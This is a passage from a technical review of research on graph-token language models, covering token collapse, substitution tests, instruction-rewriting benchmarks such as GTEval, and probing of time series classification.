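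| Average token, no serialised graph | 65.5% | 30.7% | 42.4% |
| Learned constant (trained anew) | 85.6% | 81.4% | 71.3% |

Replacing each graph token with the average token keeps what all the tokens share and removes what distinguishes them. If the model relied on those differences, accuracy should fall, but the largest drop is only 1.8 points, on WebQSP. A second version of the test, which shrinks each token's deviation from the average to zero, gave 70.7% accuracy on that dataset, so the drop is probably noise.

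An average might do no harm even if false information would mislead the model, so the next two tests used a real token from the wrong example. In G-Retriever, these tests differ only in which example supplies the token, because the encoder never receives the question. Accuracy again barely changed. The researchers also damaged one part of the graph at a time before computing the token, by replacing the node descriptions, rewiring the edges or resampling the relations. None of these changes moved accuracy by more than a point. Together, the tests rule out any substantial reliance on the token's information about a particular graph.

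Replacing the token with zeros nearly destroys performance, but the average token works, so the model depends on the part that tokens share across graphs. That part also has to be roughly as long as it was in training. On ExplaGraphs, shrinking the token to the length of a word embedding while keeping its direction cut accuracy to 3.6%, as low as with zeros.

Removing the serialised graph lowers accuracy by between 19 and 51 points, so the text is the model's main source of information about the graph. Without the text, replacing the correct token with the average one changes accuracy by about a point at most, so a model trained with both sources does not fall back on the token when the text is missing. These tests do not cover a model trained without the text, which might learn to use the token.

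The last row shows a system trained without any graph input to the token. A learned constant replaces the encoder's output and passes through the same type of projector. This system matches or slightly exceeds G-Retriever on all three benchmarks, so the token's benefit does not depend on the graph, even during training. The collapsed token works mainly as a soft prompt that is nearly the same for every question.

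He and colleagues compared G-Retriever with an ordinary soft prompt, which made the graph encoder look valuable because the soft prompt does much worse. In the new runs, the soft prompt scores 60.6% on ExplaGraphs and 52.2% on WebQSP. But it has only 40,960 trained parameters, compared with 10.5 million for the constant and its projector and 31.5 million for G-Retriever. The constant closes the gap without using a graph, so the gap is not evidence that the encoder helps.

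A small effect does show up in negative log-likelihood, a more sensitive measure that rises when the model gives the correct answer a lower probability, even if its written answer stays the same. On WebQSP, using a token from another graph raised it by 0.018. That is well above the variation between identical runs, but below the researchers' 0.03 threshold for a meaningful effect.

### Exceptions and later systems

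Qwen on ExplaGraphs is the main exception. Its tokens are just as collapsed, with a cosine of 0.998, yet a token from another graph lowered accuracy by 4.5 points (p < 0.05). Di Francesco and colleagues conclude that a nearly collapsed token can still affect answers, but the evidence is mixed. The drop amounts to 25 questions, the researchers did not correct for their many tests, and another question's token lowered accuracy by only 2.2 points, which was not significant. Without the serialised graph, accuracy rose from 74.4% to 78.9%, and the average token did exactly as well as the correct one.

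Qwen on WebQSP is a second exception when the serialised graph is missing. Substituting the average token lowered accuracy by 3.8 points and substituting another question's token lowered it by 2.1, both large enough drops to count. In another Qwen system, trained with a different budget, the average token raised accuracy slightly, so this effect is not stable either.

Collapse also occurs in newer systems. The researchers examined six configurations of three later methods, GRAG, GRETPool and GraSP, on WebQSP. Some supply up to 100 tokens per graph, and GRAG's encoder also receives the question. The average cosines were still between 0.998 and 1.000, and replacing the tokens never meaningfully lowered accuracy while the text was present. GraSP scored 81.5%, far above G-Retriever, although its tokens were just as uninformative in these tests. The comparison used G-Retriever's selected subgraphs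 and a single training run per configuration, so it does not show how well the published versions use their tokens.

### Why the tokens collapse

One suspect is the sigmoid function inside the projector. It converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and near zero it behaves like $\sigma(x)\approx\frac12+\frac14x$. The projector multiplies the encoder's output $h$ by a matrix, applies the sigmoid, and multiplies by a second matrix. If the numbers entering the sigmoid are small, the token is roughly

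$$P(h)\approx\underbrace{\tfrac12W_2\mathbf{1}+\tfrac14W_2b_1+b_2}_{\text{same for every graph}}+\tfrac14W_2W_1h$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the matrices, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are trained offsets, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The first three terms do the work of (10, 10) in the earlier example. The only term that depends on the graph shrinks to a quarter.

Even an untrained projector has this effect. It mapped 500 random inputs of length 10 to vectors with an average cosine of 0.992. The cosine fell, to 0.735, only when the inputs had length 100, which is far longer than anything a trained encoder produces.

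The other suspect is training on answers alone. The language model can answer from the serialised graph and a constant prompt, so nothing in the training rewards tokens for being different. To separate the two causes, Di Francesco and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with GELU, a function that maps zero to zero and so adds no constant. They also trained some encoders separately, in a way that rewards distinct outputs, and then froze them. The results on ExplaGraphs were:

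| Encoder | Function in projector | Token cosine before projector training | Token cosine after training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on answers | Sigmoid | 1.000 | 0.997 | 85.6% |
| Trained on answers | GELU | 0.992 | 0.914 | 73.3% |
| Trained separately, frozen | Sigmoid | 0.987 | 0.992 | 84.5% |
| Trained separately, frozen | GELU | 0.091 | 0.323 | 57.8% |

Changing only one of the two leaves the tokens very similar. Changing both makes them distinct, but accuracy drops below 58.8%, the score from always giving the more common answer. The experiment suggests that both causes contribute, but it doesn't measure how much each does. The sigmoid cannot be essential to the collapse in general, because GraSP's tokens collapse even though its projector uses the hyperbolic tangent, which maps zero to zero.

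Work on another kind of system supports the suspicion about training. *Learning Graph Representations via Predictive Language Supervision* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of training a graph encoder on graphs paired with descriptions: predicting the description word by word, matching each graph's vector with its description's vector, and predicting the description's vector from the graph. When the encoders were frozen and tested on classifying nodes, word prediction led to 25.6% accuracy, matching to 56.0% and vector prediction to 59.6%. Word prediction is evidently a weak way to teach an encoder about graphs, although this study did not measure token collapse.

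### Tokens that differ but go unused

The repair that Di Francesco and colleagues propose has two stages. The first trains the graph encoder without the language model. The encoder now receives the question along with the graph, and learns to produce a vector $h_i$ that is closer to the embedding $s_i$ of its own target text than to the embeddings of about 2,000 others:

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(h_i,s_i)/\kappa}}{e^{\cos(h_i,s_i)/\kappa}+\sum_j e^{\cos(h_i,s_j)/\kappa}}$$

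Here $j$ runs over the other targets, and $\kappa$ is 0.07, so small differences in cosine have a large effect. The target is the correct answer for WebQSP and SceneGraphs. ExplaGraphs has only two possible answers, too few to tell its graphs apart, so its target is the serialised graph.

The second stage freezes the encoder and trains a projector with a GELU activation on the original task. It also adds a second token, which is learned but is the same for every question. This token can act as the soft prompt, leaving the graph token free to vary.

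The next table compares G-Retriever with the repaired system. The last column gives the change in the repaired system's accuracy when the researchers compute its graph token from a different graph and the original question.

| Model and benchmark | G-Retriever | Repaired system | Token cosine after repair | Change with another graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, WebQSP | 70.3% | 69.9% | 0.142 | −2.0 |
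| Llama-2, SceneGraphs | 81.4% | 72.5% | 0.133 | −5.3 |
| Llama-2, ExplaGraphs | 85.6% | 85.7% | 0.099 | −1.4 |
| Qwen2.5, WebQSP | 57.1% | 65.8% | 0.200 | −2.1 |
| Qwen2.5, SceneGraphs | 76.1% | 72.7% | 0.139 | −6.5 |
| Qwen2.5, ExplaGraphs | 74.4% | 83.9% | 0.103 | +0.4 |

The repair always makes the tokens distinct, but whether the model uses them depends on the benchmark. On SceneGraphs, both models clearly use them, yet both are less accurate than with the collapsed token. On ExplaGraphs, Qwen gains almost ten points even though it does not use the graph in the token. On WebQSP, Qwen gains nearly nine points but loses only two when the token comes from another graph, so most of the gain must come from something other than the graph in the token.

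Part of the loss on SceneGraphs is due to the first stage memorising many of the training answers. Its tokens are therefore more reliable on training questions than on new ones, and the language model may learn to rely on them too much. Training the two stages on separate halves of the data raised accuracy with Llama-2 to about 77%, close to that of a G-Retriever trained on half the data. Giving the model another question's token still lowered accuracy, by 2.5 to 4.5 points in two runs.

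Graph tokens can contain information that the model does not use. On ExplaGraphs with Llama-2, a probe ranked 277 candidate serialised graphs by how well they matched each repaired token. The correct graph had a median rank of 41, compared with 139 for a constant token, so the repaired token contains a good deal of information about its graph. Yet swapping in a token from another graph had no clear effect on the answers, with or without the serialised graph in the prompt. The graphs may matter little to this task, since the chat version of Llama-2, without training, scored 61.0% from the arguments alone and only 64.3% with the complete graph as text.

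The probe can also miss information that the model uses, because it is linear and compares each token with a compressed summary of the graph's text. With Qwen on SceneGraphs, the correct graph had a median rank of 450, barely better than the 500 for a constant token, yet substituting another graph's token hurt performance most in this setting.

A model can also use a token for something other than the graph. In one variant, Di Francesco and colleagues blanked out the node descriptions in the encoder's input, so the token came mostly from the question. With Llama-2 on SceneGraphs, replacing the token with one from another question lowered accuracy by 9.6 points, while replacing it with one computed from another graph and the original question made no difference. The token was carrying the question and a guess at the answer, so the drop in accuracy does not by itself show that the model used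 the graph.

Hiding 40% of the serialised edges during training on WebQSP made the text less reliable, but this did not force the model to use the graph in the token either. The model instead learned to handle the missing edges. With the complete text restored at test time, computing the token from other graphs' node descriptions raised accuracy by two points.

### Graph tokens against soft prompts

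In *A Graph Talks, But Who's Listening?*, Petkar, K and colleagues (2025) independently tested other graph-token systems, including GraphToken, against a soft prompt that had the same number of vectors but did not change from graph to graph. They used six node-classification datasets, and each prompt included the text of the node to be classified but not that of its neighbours. The table gives results with Llama3-8B as the language model and results for GraphSAGE, a graph neural network used without a language model.

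| Dataset | GraphSAGE alone | GraphToken | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arxiv (papers) | 73.0% | 75.5% | 76.0% |
| History (books) | 83.2% | 85.9% | 85.0% |
| Computers (products) | 93.1% | 76.1% | 74.3% |
| Photo (products) | 96.5% | 76.6% | 74.9% |
| Cora (papers) | 87.3% | 86.7% | 28.7% |
| CiteSeer (papers) | 72.3% | 53.2% | 18.2% |

On the first four datasets, the graph tokens improve on a soft prompt by at most two points. On Computers and Photo, GraphSAGE alone does far better than the language model with graph tokens, so the graph contains much more useful information than the model gets from the tokens. But GraphSAGE trained for many more passes through the data, which may explain some of its lead.

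On Cora and CiteSeer, by contrast, the graph tokens greatly raise accuracy, so they do carry information that the model uses. But a linear probe on the tokens does nearly as well as the full system, and GraphSAGE alone does better. Petkar and colleagues conclude that the language model uses a lot of compute only to read out what the graph encoder has already computed.

They also conclude from the soft prompt's failure that the papers' text is insufficient. That is doubtful for Cora, because o4-mini reached 64.2% there from a paper's own title in Finkelshtein and colleagues' experiments. The soft prompt was trained for only one pass through the data, so it may have been trained badly. The graph tokens could beat a well-trained prompt by much less than 58 points.

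A single source of information is often enough on these datasets, so Petkar and colleagues built CLEGR, a benchmark of 1,000 subway networks, typically with about 27 stations each. The names and connections are invented, so a model cannot answer from memory. Half of the networks come with factual questions, such as what music plays at a station, and half with reasoning questions, such as how many stations lie on the shortest route that avoids dirty stations.

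All the systems handled the factual questions well, but graph tokens gave little or no advantage over a soft prompt on reasoning. G-Retriever did worse than the others. The researchers suspect that it selected the wrong part of the network and so left the model without the facts it needed. On networks about three times as large, the graph-token and soft-prompt systems lost accuracy at about the same rate.

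The prompt in these experiments also included the full list of stations and connections. CLEGR's reasoning questions therefore require the graph, but the model can get it from this text instead of the graph token. The results show that a graph token adds little when the prompt already describes the whole graph, as in G-Retriever, but they cannot show what the token would add without that description.

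The researchers also built a version of CLEGR about computer networks, with these results:

| System with Llama3-8B | Trained on subways, tested on computers | Trained and tested on computers |
|---|---|---|
| GraphToken | 33.2% | 52.3% |
| TEA-GLM | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| Soft prompt | 30.9% | 48.2% |

TEA-GLM, another graph-token system, pretrains its encoder to produce vectors aligned with word embeddings. In the transfer test, both graph-token systems scored slightly higher than the soft prompt, as they did with two other language models. The leads ranged from 0.5 to 3.9 points. Petkar and colleagues reasonably call gains of this size negligible, but they were consistently in the same direction, so the tokens may help slightly. GraphToken's four-point lead in the last column also suggests that the tokens can sometimes help when the model also has the text.

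### Training the token to hold the graph

If training on answers gives tokens no reason to differ, another training goal might supply one. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the term graph-tokenising models, propose reconstructive graph instruction tuning (2026). Their argument uses mutual information, written $I(a;b)$, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $x$ be the next word, $g$ the model's internal activations at the graph tokens, and $t$ those at the preceding text. Then

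$$I(x;g\mid t)=I(x;g)+I(x;t\mid g)-I(x;t)$$

The left side of the equation measures how much the graph tokens add to the prediction once the text is known. Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary training mainly improves the second term on the right, which concerns the text, and improves the first only indirectly. But their proof shows that the ordinary training loss increases the left side as a whole, so the equation alone does not explain why models make little use of graph tokens. A simpler explanation for G-Retriever is that if the serialised graph already determines the answer, the left side is zero however much information the token contains.

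They also prove an upper limit, where $G$ is the graph itself:

$$I(x;g\mid t)\le I(G;g)$$

If the token is identical for every graph, the right side is zero and the token cannot help. Raising the limit allows the graph to help but does not guarantee that it will.

To raise the limit, Zhang and colleagues include the language model's outputs at the graph tokens in the training, whereas other systems ignore these outputs. Their system turns a node and a sample of its neighbours into a sequence of tokens, one per position in a tree around the node. In the most successful of three versions, small trained networks use the outputs at these tokens to rebuild the vectors of the node descriptions and predict which nodes share an edge. Errors in this reconstruction add to the usual loss for wrong words. The other two versions reconstruct vectors produced by a separately trained graph network, one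 by matching them directly and the other by removing noise from them.

This does force the tokens to hold information about the graph. They come first in the input, where the model cannot attend to the text that follows, so the reconstruction has to work from the tokens themselves. The reconstruction would fail if every graph had the same tokens.

The main comparison is with LLaGA, which serialises neighbourhoods into tokens in the same way but trains only on text. Both systems use Vicuna-7B, and the reconstructive system fine-tunes it with LoRA.

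| Task and dataset | LLaGA | With reconstruction of descriptions and edges |
|---|---|---|
| Classify nodes, Cora | 88.8% | 89.9% |
| Classify nodes, Pubmed | 90.3% | 91.2% |
| Classify nodes, Arxiv | 74.6% | 75.0% |
| Classify nodes, Reddit | 66.4% | 68.6% |
| Predict links, Cora | 82.2% | 89.0% |
| Predict links, Pubmed | 91.8% | 94.8% |
| Predict links, Reddit | 79.7% | 81.9% |

The gains are small for node classification and larger for link prediction. Part of the gain on link prediction could come from training on almost the same task, reconstructing edges. But the version trained to match a graph network's vectors directly is not trained to reconstruct edges, and it did just as well on link prediction on Cora, at 89.9%. Removing only the reconstruction loss lowered accuracy, so the extra training goal seems to help.

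Zhang and colleagues report that their model attends more to the graph tokens than LLaGA does, and take this as a sign that it understands graphs better. But attention alone does not show that a token's content changes the answer, and they did not test this by replacing the tokens with those of another graph. They also describe the reconstruction loss as a form of regularisation, which can improve accuracy without making the model use the graph. The replacement test matters because graph tokens can raise accuracy even when the model does not use their graph content, as they did for Qwen, which gained ten points on ExplaGraphs.

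## Can new instructions change what a model does with the same graph tokens?

Another test keeps the graph tokens the same and changes the question, the reverse of the substitution tests in the previous section. If a model treats the tokens as a description of a graph, a different question should get a different answer. If it has only learned in training to respond to the tokens with one kind of answer, it will keep giving that kind of answer whatever the user asks.

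Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built such a test, GTEval, in *Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models*. They used the released weights of six published graph-token models and rewrote the instruction in four ways. For each way, they drafted ten wordings with ChatGPT's help, and experts checked them.

### One paper, four new instructions

One of the test papers is "HarDNN: Feature Map Vulnerability Evaluation in CNNs", about the reliability of neural networks in safety-critical uses. The original prompt supplies the graph tokens, lists 40 fields of computer science and asks which field the paper belongs to. The correct answer is "cs.LG (Machine Learning)". The four rewrites are:

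- Rephrasing makes the same request in other words, such as "classify the central node into one of the 40 given categories". The answer is still machine learning.
- Relabelling replaces the list with new categories that summarise the old ones. The answer becomes "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning".
- Reversing asks for the "least probable" of the 40 fields. The expected answer in the paper's example is cryptography and security.
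- Randomising replaces the request with an irrelevant sentence, "the ducks are planning to organize a concert in the park". The tokens and the list of fields stay in the prompt, but the model should no longer classify the paper.

The expected answer for reversing is doubtful because a paper about vulnerability is closer to security than to many other fields. This does not affect the scores, since any answer other than machine learning counts as correct.

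### Six models

LLaGA and TEA-GLM appeared in the previous section. GraphGPT and GraphTranslator also compute their tokens with a pretrained graph neural network. GOFA places graph-network layers between the layers of a language model, and InstructGLM combines tokens with sentences about which nodes are connected. The table averages each model's results over its own datasets, so the rows are not directly comparable.

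| Model | Original | Rephrased | Relabelled | Reversed | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaGA | 84.3% | 81.5% | 13.5% | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| InstructGLM | 82.4% | 56.4% | invalid | 14.6% | invalid |
| GOFA | 70.0% | 68.7% | 74.6% | 3.0% | 4.1% |
| GraphGPT | 54.0% | 44.1% | 36.5% | 47.6% | 82.4% |
| TEA-GLM | 47.5% | 35.7% | 35.3% | 55.5% | 60.3% |
| GraphTranslator | 26.6% | 16.0% | 20.9% | 70.7% | 91.1% |

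LLaGA handles rephrased instructions well, but it keeps classifying papers when the instructions change in other ways. When asked for the least probable field, it still gave its original answer for about 97% of the papers it had classified correctly. It also named at least one field in about 97% of its responses to the prompt about ducks. Zhang and colleagues call this over-insensitivity to instructions, and they put GOFA in the same group. But GOFA handles the new categories at least as well as the old ones, so it responds to part of the prompt.

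They call the other four models over-sensitive, because their accuracy falls when only the wording changes. InstructGLM's drop varied widely between datasets, which its average does not show. Rephrasing cut its accuracy from 78.6% to 39.2% on Cora and from 91.9% to 55.1% on Pubmed, but only from 76.9% to 75.0% on Arxiv. When given new categories or the irrelevant sentence, it produced blanks or "yes".

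An earlier study, *TrustGLM* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), interpreted LLaGA's stability as robustness. It attacked graph-token models by shuffling the list of categories or adding false ones. On Cora, shuffling barely changed LLaGA's accuracy (87.8% to 87.5%), while that of GraphPrompter, another graph-token model, fell from 67.7% to 53.1%. But a model that makes little use of the list would pass this test and fail relabelling, so the two studies may have measured the same property. LLaGA does make some use of the list, since shuffling lowered its accuracy on a dataset of sports products from 91.3% to 83.1%.

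### What counts as a correct response

For the original and rephrased instructions, an answer is correct if it contains the right category and no other. The same rule holds for the new categories used in relabelling, except that an answer is also wrong if it contains an old category. The new categories may be easier because they summarise the old ones. This could explain why GOFA did better with them, and why GraphGPT's accuracy rose from 18.7% to 30.3% on Cora-70, a version of Cora with 70 categories.

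The measure for reversing is much looser. It considers only the papers that a model first classified correctly, a set called $V_{\text{corr}}$:

$$\text{Reverse}=1-\frac{\text{papers in }V_{\text{corr}}\text{ that still get the original answer}}{\text{papers in }V_{\text{corr}}}$$

A model gets full marks even if it names the second most likely field, lists several fields or writes nonsense. Random guessing would score 97.5% with 40 fields and about 67% with Pubmed's three categories. All six models score below random guessing on every dataset. LLaGA's 2.7% is therefore strong evidence of failure, but GraphTranslator's 70.7% does not show that it understood the request.

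GraphTranslator's answers are also unstable. Rephrasing lowered its accuracy from 26.6% to 16.0%, so it lost at least 39% of its correct answers even though the task had not changed. The same instability would count as success under the reversed instruction. The weaker classifiers in the table mostly score higher on reversing, as expected if unstable answers raise the score.

GraphGPT's results on Cora-70 need the same caution. It scores 74.5% on reversing and 89.8% on the irrelevant sentence, but its original accuracy is 18.7%. The reversing score is therefore based on fewer than one paper in five, and the irrelevant-sentence score rises whenever the model fails to write a valid category, whatever the reason.

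InstructGLM is the clearest example of a prompt's wording mattering more than its meaning. On Cora, it still gave 84% of its originally correct answers when asked for the least probable category, but at most half of them when asked for the right category in new words.

The scoring for the irrelevant sentence is also flawed, because the formula counts any response that names none of the categories as correct. By that rule, InstructGLM's blank responses should have been counted as correct. Zhang and colleagues sensibly marked them invalid, but the formula would still count incoherent answers from the other models as correct. It is also unclear whether classifying the paper is wrong here, since a person given a paper, a list of fields and a sentence about ducks might reasonably guess that they were meant to classify the paper.

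### The tokens and the text beside them

A model could follow a new instruction without using its graph tokens. GraphGPT and TEA-GLM also receive the title and abstract of the paper they are labelling, and could relabel it from that text alone. LLaGA receives only the tokens and the instruction.

To see how much each model depends on the graph, Zhang and colleagues altered the links with an algorithm called PRBCD, which searches for damaging changes. It could change as many links for each node as the node originally had. These are the results on Pubmed, including a graph convolutional network (GCN), which uses no language model:

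| Model | Original links | Altered links |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 80.9% | 23.6% |
| LLaGA | 92.1% | 60.3% |
| GraphGPT | 80.7% | 80.5% |
| TEA-GLM | 79.5% | 79.2% |

LLaGA clearly depends on the graph in its tokens, even though its output barely changes when the instructions are reversed or irrelevant. GraphGPT and TEA-GLM classify equally well when given the wrong links, so they probably rely mostly on the text. If so, their better scores with new instructions are weak evidence of how they use graph tokens.

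The attack can't prove that the other two models ignore the graph, because changes that lower one network's accuracy may not lower another's. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues designed their attacks against a GCN and then applied them to language models. One attack, Nettack, lowered LLaGA's accuracy on Pubmed from 89.0% to 56.6% but hardly changed GraphPrompter's (94.4% to 94.1%). On Cora, however, it lowered GraphPrompter's from 67.7% to 60.5%. A more direct test would give each model another paper's graph tokens under every instruction, with the text unchanged. GTEval does not include this test.

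### Attention is weak evidence of use

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much LLaGA and GraphGPT attend to different parts of the prompt while answering. They divided it into graph tokens, ordinary instruction tokens and the key words of each rewrite, such as "least probable". Both models attend to the graph tokens in early, middle and late layers. LLaGA attends least to the key words, while GraphGPT attends to them much more, especially in the reversed instruction. This difference fits their scores, but two models are too few to establish a link between attention and scores.

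Other measurements of attention are less favourable. *LoReC* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that text receives over 90% of the attention in a graph-token model's deeper layers, and that attention to graph tokens falls as the answer gets longer. On the CiteSeer papers, Qwen3-8B given only text performed about as well as GraphPrompter given a graph.

A model can also attend to tokens that don't represent any node. In *When Graph Tokens Sink*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied graph tokens that produce unusually large activations in LLaGA. The two tokens with the largest activations were always padding, which fills the sequence when a node has too few neighbours. The model attended more to this padding when the prompt contained fewer real neighbours. Removing the two tokens lowered accuracy on Cora from 88.4% to 88.0%, while removing two random tokens from outside the high-activation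 group lowered it to 80.5%. A similar removal test under each of GTEval's instructions would be better evidence than attention of whether the instructions change how the model uses graph tokens.

### More training on varied instructions

If the models fail because they have seen only one instruction, training on more of them might help. Zhang and colleagues trained LLaGA and GraphGPT further on rephrased and relabelled instructions, without adding any papers. (The caption of their results table names randomising instead of relabelling, but the text and the results both fit relabelling.) The average scores were:

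| Instruction | LLaGA before | LLaGA after | GraphGPT before | GraphGPT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.3% | 86.1% | 54.0% | 58.9% |
| Rephrased | 81.5% | 85.9% | 44.1% | 58.3% |
| Relabelled | 13.5% | 89.9% | 36.5% | 57.9% |
| Reversed | 2.7% | 1.6% | 47.6% | 27.7% |
| Irrelevant sentence | 3.0% | 0.0% | 82.4% | 66.4% |

LLaGA's rise from 13.5% to 89.9% shows that its graph tokens can support more than one set of answers, so the earlier failure was not due to missing information. But if the test used the same categories as the extra training, LLaGA may have only learned a second list of categories. A third list that it had never seen would test whether it can apply new ones.

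Neither model improved on the two kinds of instruction left out of the training. GraphGPT's lower scores on these are hard to interpret, because a model that classifies more consistently will lose points on both measures. LLaGA's result is clearer, because it still named a category in every response to the irrelevant sentence after the extra training.

Zhang, Sheng and colleagues found the same benefit when they trained GraphPrompter with shuffled lists. Its accuracy on shuffled lists from Cora rose from 53.1% to 69.9%. They did not test whether this training helped with other kinds of instruction.

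### Models that receive only text

Zhang and colleagues gave the same instructions to GPT-3.5 with each paper's text in place of graph tokens. Averaged over Cora, Pubmed and Arxiv, it scored 66.8% with the original instruction, 60.3% with new categories, 89.6% on reversing and 97.5% on the irrelevant sentence. GPT-4o, tested only on Cora, gave similar results. It follows the instructions far better than LLaGA but classifies less accurately, scoring 70.1% on Cora against LLaGA's 87.5%.

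The gap in accuracy doesn't fairly compare text with tokens, because LLaGA was trained on 60% of the papers in Cora and the GPT models had no training on the task. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are also old, and the newer o4-mini reached 83.4% on Cora with a text prompt in Finkelshtein and colleagues' experiments.

Text-only models are sensitive to wording too. When GPT-3.5 also received the titles and labels of neighbouring papers, rephrasing raised its accuracy from 69.4% to 80.8% on Cora and from 47.4% to 60.3% on Arxiv. These changes are larger than any that rephrasing caused in LLaGA.

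The comparison also doesn't control for the language model, because LLaGA, GraphGPT and TEA-GLM all use Vicuna-7B, while the text-only tests use much stronger models. If Vicuna-7B cannot name the least probable category even from a paper's abstract, the graph tokens do not explain the failure. To tell whether the graph tokens or the language model caused it, GTEval would need to give each underlying model the same instructions with text in place of graph tokens.

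### Newer language models

The six models in GTEval are built on Vicuna-7B, the first Llama, Mistral-7B and ChatGLM2, all from 2023. Newer language models follow instructions much better, so the results do not establish a limit on graph tokens in general.

In *Agentic Graph Token Reasoning*, Peng and Yang (2026) rebuilt several graph-token methods on Qwen2.5, trained them only on Arxiv papers and tested them on other datasets. This resembles relabelling, except that the graphs change along with the categories. The new method in the study lets the model choose which part of the graph to encode at each step, and it can also request the node's text. The last column shows Qwen2.5-3B without training or graph tokens:

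| Test data | LLaGA | TEA-GLM | New method | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 49.0% | 56.3% | 82.0% | 74.6% |
| CiteSeer | 19.0% | 51.9% | 54.4% | 58.8% |
| Products | 1.4% | 35.7% | 55.8% | 50.5% |
| STRING-db (proteins) | 0.7% | 20.0% | 37.4% | 36.3% |

On Cora, LLaGA scored 4.6%, well below the 14% expected from guessing among seven categories. It may still have been outputting the Arxiv categories from its training. Using a newer language model in LLaGA did not solve the problem. The new method does much better than LLaGA, but its lead over untrained Qwen is modest, and on CiteSeer it does worse than Qwen.

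Peng and Yang credit the graph tokens, because the version with tokens averaged 57.4% on these datasets, while a version that received text instead averaged 28.1%. But the text version scored only 32.6% on PubMed, where Qwen had scored 74.6% before any training. Training on Arxiv had evidently made the text version worse at classifying other papers, so the gap is poor evidence that tokens are the better format.

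*GraphInfer-Bench* (Peng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether graph-token models can learn other tasks if trained on them. None of the seven methods, all rebuilt on Llama-3-8B, scored above 0.102 on a scale from 0 to 1 at finding the one node that does not belong in a group. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.642 and GPT-5 scored 0.458 from text, without training on the task. When LLaGA also received the titles of all nodes within two links, its score on Arxiv rose from 0.104 to 0.563. The missing information was largely in the titles, so better instruction-following alone would not have fixed this failure.

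A different design lets the instruction change the graph tokens. *UniGTE* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) gives the encoder the task description along with the graph. The encoder, itself a language model, condenses both into a few vectors for a second, frozen language model. The instructions "most probable" and "least probable" could therefore produce different vectors from the same graph. The frozen model also receives details of the question, which can include a paper's title and abstract, so good results could still come partly from that text. Wang and colleagues tested UniGTE on new datasets and a new type of task, but not on reversed or irrelevant instructions.

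## Does a failed prompt show that the model lacks the ability?

In *Language Models Still Struggle to Zero-shot Reason about Time Series* (Merrill, Tan and colleagues, 2024), language models did little better than chance at identifying what had produced a time series. The researchers had GPT-4 invent about 8,700 scenarios, such as a worker's productivity over a year, and write a program to generate a series for each. A model then received the numbers, without units or dates, and chose between four descriptions, so guessing would score 25%. Two small Llama models scored 27% and 28%, and GPT-4 scored 33.5%. Ten people with experience in data science, who looked at the series as unlabelled graphs, scored 66.1%.

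Merrill and colleagues took these results, and similar ones on other questions, as a sign that the language models of the time could not reason about time series. But a model can fail a question for other reasons. The relevant information may be present in its activations but not affect the answer, or the model may need a different wording, a different input format or more reasoning before it answers.

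### Where the benchmarks stand in 2026

Merrill and colleagues also asked "what if" questions about the series. Their first set could not show whether GPT-4 used the series, because it scored 92.3% with the series and 92.6% without it. They then asked questions about pairs of series, dropping those that GPT-3.5 could answer without any data. People scored 67.0% on these, while GPT-4 scored 52.7% with the series and 51.3% without. GPT-4 had written the questions, so it may have recognised its own style of answer. When the researchers added a wrong option close to the right one in 144 questions, its score fell to 28.4%, both with and without the series.

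Newer models do much better on the pairs. In *Twice Upon a Time*, Zisling, Nochumsohn and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on 100 of these questions. It scored 73.0% from the numbers, 67.5% from graphs and 76.0% from both. GPT-4o scored 51.0% from the numbers, so the sample was not unusually easy. GPT-5 is roughly level with the people tested in 2024, or slightly ahead. But the study did not test GPT-5 without the series, so some of the improvement could come from better guessing.

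Results vary greatly by task on *TSRBench* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a broader benchmark of 4,125 problems from 14 domains. GPT-5 had the best overall score, 55.6%, when it received both numbers and graphs. It recognised patterns such as trends and cycles 84.9% of the time but named the source of a series only 38.9% of the time. The 38.9% is not comparable with GPT-4's 33.5%, because the questions are different and some are very hard. In one, the model must tell from half a second of accelerometer readings which of six activities a person was doing.

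GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so these scores do not show the limit of current models. In *TimeSage-EV* (2026), a benchmark for agents that analyse series as new data arrive, GPT-5.4 scored 86.0. The agents identified the state of a series and detected changes well, but were weaker on questions about the future.

### The same prompt, with and without a probe

A model's written answer is only one way to find out what it has extracted from a time series. In *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification*, Schumacher and colleagues prompted models and recorded both the answer and the activations at the prompt's last token. They then trained a separate probe on each layer's activations to predict the correct class.

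The experiments covered six datasets and three open models that accept images: Llama 3.2 with 11 billion parameters, Mistral Small 3.1 with 24 billion and Qwen2.5-VL with 32 billion. Each series appeared as spaced digits, as an image or as both. For one dataset, the prompt asks whether a computer is a desktop or a laptop, given its power use over 24 hours. It includes hints, for example that laptops usually use less power, and an instruction not to explain the reasoning.

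The measure is the macro F1 score. For each class $c$, precision $P_c$ is the share of answers naming that class that are correct, and recall $R_c$ is the share of the class's examples that the model identifies. The score averages a combination of the two over all $C$ classes:

$$\mathrm{F1}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{2P_cR_c}{P_c+R_c}$$

A perfect classifier scores 1. Picking classes at random would average about 0.27 over these six datasets.

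When the models received both digits and images, their written answers averaged 0.150 for Llama, 0.261 for Mistral and 0.242 for Qwen, all below random guessing. The probes averaged 0.611, 0.649 and 0.672, respectively. The gap also appeared in two models that received only text. Gemma 2 scored 0.206 with written answers and 0.596 with probes, and OpenAI's gpt-oss scored 0.202 and 0.466.

Schumacher and colleagues write that the probes often match or exceed specialised time series models. The probes do so on some datasets, but three specialised encoders averaged between 0.758 and 0.791, well above every probe.

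### A network that has learned nothing

A probe can succeed because the model has learned something useful about time series, or simply because the input is still recoverable after passing through the network. To separate these, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Llama with random weights. It averaged 0.583, close to the 0.611 for the real Llama:

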